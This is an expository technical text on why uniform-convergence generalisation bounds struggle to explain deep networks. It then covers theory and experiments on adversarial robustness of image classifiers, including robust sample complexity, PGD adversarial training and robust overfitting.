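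The bound has $\sqrt n$ in its denominator, so it shrinks as the training set grows only if the weight terms grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this by training five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST training sets of different sizes, updating the weights after each example. To make the networks comparable, they stopped training once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

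| Quantity | Growth with training set size $n$ | Effect of ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ | falls to 37% of its value |
| Distance from initialisation | at least $n^{0.4}$ | grows 2.5 times |
| Product of spectral norms | about $n$ | grows 10 times |
| The bounds | at least $n^{0.68}$ | grow 4.8 times |

Like the test error, an older bound based on the VC dimension falls as the number of training images $n$ grows. It is proportional to depth times width divided by $\sqrt n$. For this network and all 60,000 MNIST training images, that ratio is about 21, so the bound is vacuous.

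The upward trend depends on the training settings. When Nagarajan and Kolter used batches of 32 examples, the bounds fell as $n^{-0.23}$, but the test error fell faster, as $n^{-0.44}$. With the number of training examples fixed at 16,384, smaller batches gave slightly lower test errors but bounds about two orders of magnitude larger.

One possible explanation is that the margin may be inflated only near the training points, but *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports no strong evidence for this. More useful evidence comes from pairs of networks that started from the same weights but were trained on different samples. The distance between their trained weights also grew with $n$, although every network on the straight line between them had the same test error. Much of the change in the weights during training seems to depend on the particular sample and to have no effect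 on the test error.

### A classifier that memorises noise

Nagarajan and Kolter built an example of this that is simple enough to work out by hand. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal occupies a few coordinates and equals $2yu$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise $z$ carries no information about the label. It occupies $p$ further coordinates, with $p$ much larger than $n$, and these are independent normal variables with variance $32/p$, so the squared length of $z$ is close to 32.

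The classifier is linear, with weights that start at zero. Training adds $y$ times the input to the weights for each training example. The signals all point the same way and add up to $2nu$. The noise vectors add up to $w_2 = \sum_i y_i z_i$. The classifier is right about an input when its score, multiplied by the correct label, is positive:

$$y\,(w\cdot x) = 2nu\cdot 2u + y\,w_2\cdot z = 4 + y\,w_2\cdot z.$$

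$w_2$ contains the noise of every training example, so when the classifier is applied to one of them, that example's noise adds about 32. The noise of a fresh input is unrelated to $w_2$ and adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/p}$. If $p = 1000n$, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier errs on about 4 fresh inputs in 100,000. Reversing a training example's noise, from $z$ to $-z$, changes its contribution from about 32 to about $-32$.

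| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Fresh input | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier is therefore wrong on every example in the reversed training set. Yet the data source is exactly as likely to produce this set as the original, because normally distributed noise is symmetric.

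Because of this, uniform convergence cannot give a useful bound. A bound with confidence $1-\delta$ may ignore training sets whose total probability is at most $\delta$. On all the others, every classifier in the class must have a training error within $B$ of its test error. To make the bound as small as possible, Nagarajan and Kolter restrict the class to the classifiers that the algorithm produces from the remaining sets.

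Training sets come in pairs, each the reverse of the other, and a classifier trained on one set almost always misclassifies every example in the other. A bound could avoid all these conflicts only by excluding one set from nearly every pair, which would remove about half of the total probability. If $\delta$ is below a quarter, the bound can't exclude that much, so at least one conflicting pair remains. The classifier trained on one set of that pair has a test error of at most some small $\epsilon$ but an error of 1 on the other set, so $B \ge 1 - \epsilon$. The argument applies to every two-sided uniform convergence bound for this problem, whatever complexity measure it uses.

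People use generalisation bounds to guard against classifiers that do well on a sample and badly on fresh data, but this classifier does badly on the reversed set and well on fresh data. The theorem does not cover a bound that limits only how far test error exceeds training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but show that the standard ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound into one for a single network are in effect two-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for training with explicit regularisation. In reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer called the title's claim original but did not think it correct. The conference nonetheless gave Nagarajan and Kolter an award for outstanding new directions.

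### Bulges around the training points

A trained network can behave the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter used the concentric-spheres task of Gilmer and colleagues, with 1,000 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.1. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on training sets of 4,096 to 65,536 points, and its test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere and relabelled it to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even at the largest training set sizes.

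Flat slices through the input space show why. Near a training point, the decision boundary bulges away from the point and past the other sphere, so the spot directly opposite is misclassified. Near a new random point, the boundary stays between the spheres. The moved points are uniformly distributed over the two spheres, like the originals, so the argument about pairs applies again.

The effect occurs only when the spheres are close together and the network has many more weights than the task requires. With an outer radius of 2, the network made no errors on the test points or the moved points. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small fluctuations tied to the training set. The spheres and the linear example make this plausible, but neither establishes it for networks trained on photographs.

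### Bad data sets and adversarial examples

The bad data sets resemble adversarial examples in that an accurate classifier fails on deliberately chosen inputs. But they are made by changing training points, and the same change to a fresh input is usually harmless. In the linear example, reversing the noise of a fresh input leaves its score near 4. On the spheres, a fresh point moved to the other sphere usually lands on the correct side of the boundary.

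The changes also differ. Reversing the noise moves an input by about 11, twice its own length, which is a large change. On the spheres, the move is short but changes the correct label, and the network errs because its answer stays the same.

The linear classifier still has ordinary adversarial examples. The distance from an input to a flat boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector. The signal weights have squared length $4n$ and the noise weights about $32n$, so the weight vector has length about $6\sqrt n$. A typical fresh input has a score of about 4, which puts it about $4/(6\sqrt n) = 2/(3\sqrt n)$ from the boundary. If the classifier used only the signal, the distance would be $2/\sqrt n$, three times as large. For $n = 1{,}000$ the distances are about 0.02 and 0.06, while a typical input has length 5.7. Adding more noise coordinates pushes the test error towards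 zero but changes neither distance.

Memorised noise thus spoils both the bound and the robustness here, but either can fail without the other. In a more artificial example by Nagarajan and Kolter, the data are Gaussian and the classifier is right everywhere except at the exact negatives of its training points. Its test error is 0, but the tightest uniform convergence bound is 100%. The classifier is still not fragile, because in high dimensions those few wrong points are about as far from a fresh input as any other random data point. Conversely, small changes to the input easily fooled the linear classifier for 3s and 7s that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, even though it has only one weight per pixel and so uniform convergence holds once the training set is large enough.

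### Measures that move when the test error does not

Even a bound that is far too large might be useful if it rose and fell with the test error. Zhang and Louis (2025) tested this by making small changes to the training procedure, and they argue in *Position* that many generalisation measures are fragile. One of their main cases is the path norm. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, adds up the outputs, divides by $n$ and takes the square root.

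They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They varied the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) and the learning rate (which sets the size of the updates). The test error barely changed.

| Training procedure | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.01 | starts near $10^5$ and falls steadily |
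| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | is near $10^{-1}$ and does not move in one direction |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | starts between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and falls about ten-thousandfold |

They also corrupted an increasing share of the training labels, which makes the task harder. Changing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reversed the path norm's trend.

Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimiser when that choice changes the network's predictions. But many modern networks contain normalisation layers that cancel the overall scale of the weights. For such networks, Zhang and Louis prove that a suitable schedule of learning rates and weight penalties can inflate the weights without limit while the network computes the same function at every step. A measure based on the size of the weights then grows although no prediction has changed. Their other comparisons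 are less decisive, because two networks with the same test error can still differ in robust error, and a measure might respond to that difference.

PAC-Bayes measures built from the weights fail less obviously. The one that Zhang and Louis examine most closely depends on the squared length of the weight vector, relative to a noise level $\sigma$. It is fairly stable when the optimiser changes, but its values are nearly the same for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks' test errors on the three datasets clearly differ.

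A version that works with functions instead of weights does much better. It starts from the probability $P$ that a network with random weights labels the whole training set correctly. For a classifier drawn at random from the networks that succeed, a standard PAC-Bayes inequality becomes

$$R \le 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(2n/\delta)}{n-1}\right).$$

With 10,000 examples and two classes, there are $2^{10000}$ possible labellings. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so a random labelling typically has a $P$ of about $2^{-10000}$ or less. At 95% confidence, the bound for such a labelling is at least about 50%, the error rate of guessing. If the true labels have $P = e^{-1000}$, which is still tiny, the bound at the same confidence is below 10%. A network may be able to fit both labellings, but the bound is lower for the true labels because random weights produce them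 far more often.

In the experiments, this bound was below 100%, ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked how fast the test error fell with more data. Zhang and Louis had to reduce each dataset to two classes and estimate $P$ with a Gaussian process, a model that approximates very wide networks. The bound cannot reflect any effect of the optimiser, and it applies to a randomly drawn classifier, which need not behave like the trained network.

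### What a tight bound would leave open

Several other bounds for deep networks are below 100%. Dziugaite and Roy obtained one for MNIST in 2017, and Zhou and colleagues obtained one for ImageNet in 2019. Compression bounds rely on the fact that at most $2^k$ networks have a description of $k$ bits, so a network that compresses well belongs to a small class, however many weights it has. Lotfi and colleagues proposed particularly tight bounds of this type in 2022 and argued that the bounds explain generalisation.

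These results show that useful numerical bounds for deep networks are possible, but it is more doubtful that they explain the low test error. Zhang and Louis examined the terms of the 2022 bound and found that much of its value was the training error of the compressed network, which was large and grew towards that network's test error as $n$ increased. The complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data. The bound is still valid, but most of its value comes from measured errors, as in an estimate from a held-out test set.

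Many of the tight bounds apply to a modified network, one that has been compressed or had random noise added to its weights. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that such changes may work by suppressing noise that the network has memorised. In their linear example, setting the weights on the noise features to zero leaves an accurate classifier with very few parameters. Ordinary bounds work well for this classifier, but they do not carry over to the original one.

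The modification also increases robustness, tripling the distance from a typical input to the nearest error. As with classifiers A and B on the unit interval, even an exact bound on the test error would be nearly the same for the original and modified classifiers, since both test errors are close to zero when $p$ is large enough.

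## Applying learning theory to the robust error itself

The loss in a generalisation bound need not be the ordinary one. A theorist can replace the loss on each example with its worst value over the allowed changes, and then use the same proof. This limits the robust error, which a bound on the test error leaves open. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, write the result as follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in the class satisfies

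$$R_\epsilon(h) \le \hat R_\epsilon(h) + 2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\text{worst-case losses}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat R_\epsilon$ is the robust training error, the share of training examples on which some allowed change causes an error. The complexity term measures how well the worst-case losses of the class can match random signs. For 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 1.8 percentage points, so the other two terms largely determine the bound.

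### One example for accuracy, more for robustness

If robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning, networks might be fragile simply because their training sets are too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, make this case with a model that is simple enough to calculate by hand. A fair coin decides the label $y = \pm1$, and the input is

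$$x = y\theta + \sigma g,$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed vector of length $\sqrt d$ and $g$ consists of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. The entries of $\theta$ are about 1 in size. The noise level $\sigma$ may be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so take $d = 3{,}072$ and $\sigma = \tfrac12 d^{1/4} \approx 3.7$. On any one coordinate, the noise is then nearly four times as large as the signal. Suppose the learner sees a single example and uses $w = yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier. On a fresh input with noise $g'$, the score multiplied by the correct label is

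$$(\theta + \sigma g)\cdot(\theta + \sigma g') = d + \sigma\,\theta\cdot(g+g') + \sigma^2\, g\cdot g'.$$

The label only flips the signs of the noise, which leaves its distribution unchanged. The first term is 3,072. The others have mean 0 and a combined standard deviation of about 820, most of which comes from the last term. An error occurs only when these other terms sum to less than −3,072, which is more than 3.7 standard deviations below their mean and happens for about one input in 10,000. One training example is enough for a very low test error because the classifier combines thousands of weak clues.

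An adversary who can change each coordinate by $\epsilon$ can lower the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. The weights are mostly noise, with an average magnitude of about 3.1, so $\epsilon = 0.25$ lowers the score by about 2,360 points. The remaining 710 points are less than one standard deviation, so the robust error is about 19%. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise in the weights. With two examples the robust error falls to about 1%, and with three it falls below 0.1%.

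With $n$ examples, the weights have an average magnitude of about $0.8\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$. The attack fails on most inputs if $\epsilon$ times this is well below 1. Since $\sigma^2$ grows like $\sqrt d$, $n$ has to grow like $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for $\epsilon$ up to a quarter. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better than guessing if $n$ is below a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$.

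The second proof does not depend on the classifier. After $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta$ is a vector $\bar z$ that contains all the sample's information about the difference between the classes. If no entry of $\bar z$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract $\bar z$ from inputs labelled $+1$ and add it to the others. Given the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier errs half of the time on average. The same change works against all learning algorithms, which in this model explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues observed.

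For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55 and $\sqrt d/\ln d$ is about 7, but these figures can't be read as limits on how many times more data robust learning takes, because they omit the constants. With the noise level used above, the paper's exact formula rules out learning from one example only when $\epsilon$ is close to 1. For $\epsilon = 0.25$, it rules out nothing until $d$ reaches about 3 million. The theorem therefore establishes how the need for data grows with the dimension, but it implies little for images as small as those in CIFAR-10.

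### MNIST and CIFAR-10

The experiments are stronger evidence that data matter. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks adversarially on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, not far below robust accuracy on the training images. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted the training set almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust test accuracy was only 47%. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87% (the paper reports this as the error, evidently by mistake), so the failure was mostly in robustness.

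They also trained on subsets of different sizes. Reaching a given level of robust accuracy took considerably more examples than reaching the same level of standard accuracy. SVHN, with over 600,000 training images, was large enough to show standard accuracy levelling off well before robust accuracy did.

The difference in dimension is too small to explain the contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10, since an MNIST image has 784 pixels and $\sqrt{3072/784}$ is only about 2. Schmidt and colleagues suggest a different reason, which they illustrate with a second model. In this model, every coordinate is either $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class vector slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for a low test error, and linear classifiers again need far more for a low robust error. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any change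 smaller than 1, so it reaches a low robust error with one example.

Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. When the researchers put a rounding layer of this kind at the front of an MNIST network, the network needed far fewer examples to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where intermediate colour values carry information. So the amount of data that robustness requires depends on the shape of the distribution and on the architecture, and it can differ greatly between two tasks that are equally easy for ordinary learning.

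### How the allowed changes raise the complexity

The linear case also shows what happens to Rademacher complexity. For a classifier with weights $w$, the worst score under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$ is

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,w\cdot x' = y\,w\cdot x - \epsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes. The penalty is the same for every input. When theorists test how well the class matches $n$ random signs, the signs rarely cancel exactly and typically leave an excess of about $\sqrt n$. The class can exploit this excess by making $\|w\|_1$ large or small, which raises its complexity.

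How much it gains depends on how the class limits its weights. If $\|w\|_2 \le W$, the sum of magnitudes can reach $W\sqrt d$, by spreading the weight evenly. Yin and colleagues show that the robust complexity then exceeds the ordinary one by at most $\epsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$, and is itself at least a constant times that amount. If instead $\|w\|_1 \le W$, the factor $\sqrt d$ disappears. In experiments on MNIST, penalising the sum of magnitudes did reduce the robust generalisation gap. For deep ReLU networks with a limit $r$ on the product of the layers' spectral norms, the robust complexity is at least

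$$c\,r\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n} + \epsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\right)$$

for some constant $c$, where $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared input values.

The factor $\sqrt d$ makes the second term in the brackets grow with the dimension, but the first term grows too, because inputs with more coordinates are longer. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, then $\|X\|_F/n$ equals $0.5\sqrt{d/n}$. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, the second term is only about 6% of the first, whatever the dimension. A difference of this size cannot account for a robust gap of around 50 points on CIFAR-10. By another measure, VC dimension, the complexity of linear classifiers stays the same under attack, according to a result by Cullina and colleagues that Yin and colleagues cite.

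A further problem with deep networks is that nobody can compute their worst-case loss exactly. Attacks underestimate the robust training error, so a bound that relies on an attack is no longer guaranteed to hold. A bound can instead use a surrogate that is easier to compute and never below the true worst-case loss. Yin and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. It validly bounds the robust error, but as *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out, a bound on the surrogate's complexity does not bound the robust generalisation gap.

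### Learners that answer from outside the class

All these bounds rely on uniform convergence. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that uniform convergence of the robust error can fail completely in a class for which ordinary learning is trivial.

A version of their construction starts with $3m$ points, spaced so that no two have a common neighbour within $\epsilon$. The correct answer at all of them is "yes". The class contains one classifier for each choice of $m$ of these points. That classifier answers "no" at one input within $\epsilon$ of each chosen point and "yes" everywhere else, and no two classifiers answer "no" at the same input. The VC dimension of the class is at most 1, since no pair of inputs can receive all four combinations of answers. Every classifier is right at all $3m$ points, but an adversary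 can fool it at a third of them.

If the data come only from the $2m$ points where one of the classifiers is safe, that classifier has a robust error of 0. A sample of $m$ examples covers at most half of these points. The learner can choose a classifier that is safe at every sampled point, but this classifier is vulnerable at $m$ other points, and the sample does not show which of the unseen points never occur. On average, at least half of the vulnerable points do occur, so the average robust error is at least 25% although the robust training error is 0. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every $m$ into a single class, still with a VC dimension of at most 1, for which no amount of data is enough.

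This holds for proper learners, which have to output a classifier from the class. A learner without that restriction can achieve a robust error of 0 by taking the majority vote of any three classifiers from the first construction. At most one of them outputs "no" on any given input, so the majority vote is "yes" everywhere. The majority vote is not in the class, so a proper learner cannot output it.

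Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner using majority votes can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension under every threat model. The learner expands each training example into all its allowed versions. It then builds a series of classifiers, each robustly correct on a small group of training examples, giving more weight to the altered inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong. Their majority vote is correct on every allowed version of every training example. A small part of the training set is enough to reconstruct this vote, so a compression argument bounds its robust error on fresh data.

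The number of examples required is roughly the product of the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension, divided by the acceptable robust error. The dual dimension swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers, and it can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images, both dimensions are in the thousands, so their product is in the millions, but the dataset has only 50,000 training images. The algorithm also has to consider every allowed change to every example. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) calls this intractable in practice.

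Adversarial training is a proper learner because it outputs a single network with a fixed architecture. The construction proves that such a method can fail even with unlimited data, but the class is contrived and there is no evidence that image networks resemble it. In *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro show that their earlier learner is not optimal, give one that is, and identify a dimension that determines which classes are robustly learnable. Research continues on how many examples are needed, for instance in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026).

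### Enough data, too much computation

A learner might also have enough data but be unable to find a robust classifier in a reasonable time. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) argue that this is a more likely explanation for fragile classifiers than a lack of data.

Their argument about data starts with a list of $N$ candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust for the true distribution. Each candidate that isn't robust will probably fail on a modest sample, and the sample needed to rule out all of them grows only like $\ln N$. The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues requires a list of about $2^d$ candidates, so about $d$ examples are enough. But when $d = 3072$, no computer can check all $2^{3072}$ candidates one by one.

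Bubeck and colleagues use the statistical query model to show that there may be no shortcut. In this model, an algorithm can query the average of a function over the data distribution, with a small error in each answer, but cannot access individual examples. Many standard methods fit this description, including gradient descent, which uses average gradients.

They then construct a task in $d$ dimensions from Gaussian noise. In a few randomly chosen directions, they replace the noise with two well-separated distributions, one for each class, whose means, variances and many higher moments match those of the noise. Someone who knows the directions can classify the inputs robustly, even against large changes, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to find them. But because the moments match, averages over the data reveal almost nothing about the directions, so a statistical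 query algorithm, which uses only such averages, needs exponentially many queries. An ordinary linear classifier with low test error is easy to learn for the same task.

The theorem shows that a task can be easy to learn, and in principle easy to learn robustly, yet infeasible to learn robustly in practice, but it does not show that classifying photographs is such a task. Its proof uses a distribution designed to hide its structure from averages, and human vision suggests that at least one physical system can classify photographs robustly. The theorem also does not cover methods outside the statistical query model, such as comparing an input with its nearest training examples. Bubeck and colleagues believe that the task is hard for these methods too but cannot prove it.

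Limits on computation can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a classifier that has adversarial examples, but an attacker with limited computing power is unlikely to find them. The usual definition of robust error allows the adversary unlimited computation, so this classifier's robust error is high even though any feasible attack would mostly fail.

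### A robust bound for deep networks

The best-known bounds built from trained weights also have robust versions. Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved one that Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, take as their starting point. For a ReLU network $f$ with $L$ layers of width $q$, inputs of length at most $B$ and changes of length at most $\epsilon$, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

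$$R_\epsilon(f) \le \hat R_{\epsilon,\gamma}(f) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2L^2q\ln(Lq)\,\Phi(f)+\ln(Ln/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\right),$$

$$\Phi(f) = \prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2^2\;\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

The first term on the right is the share of training examples for which some allowed change reduces the margin to $\gamma$ or less. The rest is almost the same as in the ordinary bound by Neyshabur and colleagues. The main difference is that $B+\epsilon$ replaces $B$, because an altered input can be slightly longer than the original.

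Xiao and colleagues report that the bound exceeds $10^9$ for VGG networks, a standard type of image network, on CIFAR-10, so it is vacuous. They call the size of such bounds an open problem in both ordinary and robust learning.

Besides being too large, the bound does not explain why the robust gap can be much larger than the ordinary gap. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of at most about 55, so allowing changes of length 1 raises the complexity term for a given network by less than 2%. The bound therefore puts nearly the same limit on both gaps, yet in the experiments of Schmidt and colleagues the robust gap was several times as large as the ordinary one. This does not contradict the bound, which only sets an upper limit. The robust bound also contains the same spectral norms as the ordinary bound, and those norms grew with the training set in the experiments of Nagarajan and Kolter.

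Jin and colleagues use the bound to design a training method. They drop the usual assumption that the random weights in the PAC-Bayes argument are independent, and derive a version that depends on how the weights are correlated. They add a penalty on these correlations to adversarial training, and report better robustness on several datasets and architectures. A bound can therefore lead to a useful training method even when its numerical value is uninformative. But the penalty may work for reasons unrelated to the bound, so its success does not confirm the bound's explanation of robustness.

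Viallard and colleagues obtain informative bounds, with values below 100%, for a quantity that is easier to bound than the robust error. They draw the change to each input from a probability distribution instead of taking the worst one, and use PAC-Bayes methods to bound the resulting average error. However, this average can never exceed the robust error, so an upper limit on it is not an upper limit on the robust error. Random noise hardly affected the small MNIST network of Szegedy and colleagues, so even a perfect bound on its average error under such noise would not have revealed its adversarial examples. The method is more useful if the distribution favours changes that a known attack finds, but it then covers only that attack. Drawing several changes and counting an error if any of them succeeds gives a value closer to the robust error, but this value cannot exceed the robust error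 either.

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, tackles a different complaint, that many bounds grow with the size of the network. The method records how much the loss can rise when an input moves by a distance $t$, draws the lowest concave curve above that function, and uses the curve to limit the effect of an adversary. The resulting limit on the difference between robust and ordinary Rademacher complexity does not depend explicitly on depth, width or the spread of the inputs. The size of the network can still matter indirectly, through how fast the loss rises. (A Lipschitz constant is the simplest limit on that rise.)

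Chu's worst-case bound improves much more slowly with additional data than standard bounds do. The standard rate is $n^{-1/2}$, while Chu's bound depends on a distance that shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. For $n = 50{,}000$ images with $d = 3{,}072$ colour values each, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.004 and $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996. Halving $n^{-1/d}$ would take $2^{3072}$ times as much data. Chu acknowledges the slower rate and recommends the bound for certain networks with very many weights.

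### When the robust gap is close to zero

Even a perfect bound on the robust generalisation gap would not explain the original discovery of adversarial examples. Training and test images come from the same source, and ordinary training optimises a network's outputs only at the training images. If nearly every test image has an error within distance $\epsilon$, we should therefore expect the same of nearly every training image. The robust error is then close to 100% on both sets, so the gap is close to zero.

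The bound $R_\epsilon \le \hat R_\epsilon + B$ is vacuous for such a network even if its complexity term $B$ is zero. It also explains little, because the training term already contains all of the robust error. A theory of robustness would have to explain why training produces a network that makes errors right next to the images it has learned. A small gap between training and test error doesn't imply robustness either. A classifier that assigns each input a random but fixed label has a robust error close to 100% on both training and test data if the labels change often enough between nearby inputs, so it has almost no gap.

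The gap can nevertheless be large for smaller changes. When $n = 1{,}000$, a change of about 0.02 is enough to make Nagarajan and Kolter's noise-memorising linear classifier misclassify a typical fresh input. Training examples have scores nine times as high, so misclassifying them takes a change of about 0.19.

| Allowed change $\epsilon$ | Robust error on training examples | Robust error on fresh inputs | Gap |
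|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 0% | about 0 |
| 0.05 | 0% | about 100% | about 100 points |
| 0.25 | about 100% | about 100% | about 0 |

As the adversary becomes stronger, a single classifier's robust gap can grow from almost zero to almost the largest possible value, then fall back to zero. Any claim about the gap must therefore specify $\epsilon$. If deep networks also memorise noise in a way that pushes errors away from their training points, failure to generalise may explain part of their fragility over some range of small changes. It still cannot explain adversarial examples close to the training images.

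Schmidt and colleagues conjecture that current models lack robustness because they fail to generalise. Their argument draws on an adversarially trained network that was robust on its CIFAR-10 training images but not on new ones. Such networks have a small robust error on the training set, so a tight bound on the gap between training and test robust error would guarantee robustness on new inputs. Such a bound is still needed, since *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* reports that even improved methods leave a gap of about 20 points on CIFAR-10.

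## 1,344 networks trained on CIFAR-10: which measures follow the robust gap

The bounds on robust error are far too large to explain why a network can withstand attacks on its training images and still fail on new ones. Researchers can instead study the robust gap by training many networks in different ways, computing candidate measures for each, and checking which measures rise and fall with the gap. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* with 1,344 networks, most of which were trained with some form of adversarial training.

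### Training on the worst change an attack can find

Adversarial training solves a minimisation problem with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\ell$ for the loss. The inner maximisation looks for the allowed change to image $x_i$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images.

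For deep networks the inner problem is too hard to solve exactly, so people approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random allowed change and repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big).$$

For each colour value, the sign of the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attack moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and clipping pulls any value that has moved too far back to within $\epsilon$ of where it started. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is ten steps with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$. Ten steps can move a value by 20/255, enough to cross its whole allowed range of 16/255. Because the attack runs again for every weight update, a training step takes about nine times as much computation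 as usual, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for as long as possible is usually safe, because the test error keeps falling or levels off. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that when they used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the robust test error was lowest shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). It then rose for the rest of training, while the robust training loss kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

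| Dataset | Allowed change | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the best point in training. With early stopping, plain adversarial training did as well as TRADES, a more elaborate method that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images (robust test errors of 43.2% and 43.4%). Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test set, so these figures are slightly optimistic. Penalties on the weights and stronger image augmentation did no better than early stopping, and changing the size of the network didn't remove the overfitting. Only extra unlabelled images sometimes gave a better network,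 though the results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

Early stopping deals with only part of the problem. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trained networks on separate parts of the data and split their error on unaltered test images into variance, which measures how much the predictions vary with the part of the data used for training, and bias, the error that remains after averaging the predictions. As $\epsilon$ grew, the bias rose steadily and made up most of the error. The variance rose and then fell, peaking near the value of $\epsilon$ at which the network could no longer fit all the attacked training images.

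Early stopping reduced the variance but slightly increased the bias, while unlabelled data and pre-trained networks reduced the bias. Adding fresh random noise to the images at every update produced the same rise and fall in variance, but noise that stayed fixed throughout training did not. Some effects that seem specific to adversarial training may therefore come from training on images that keep changing.

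### Robust accuracy in 2026 and the returns to scale

Researchers usually use AutoAttack to compare robust networks. It is a fixed set of four attacks that is stronger than ten steps of PGD, and RobustBench is a public leaderboard of the results. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, rose from 44% to 71% in about six years.

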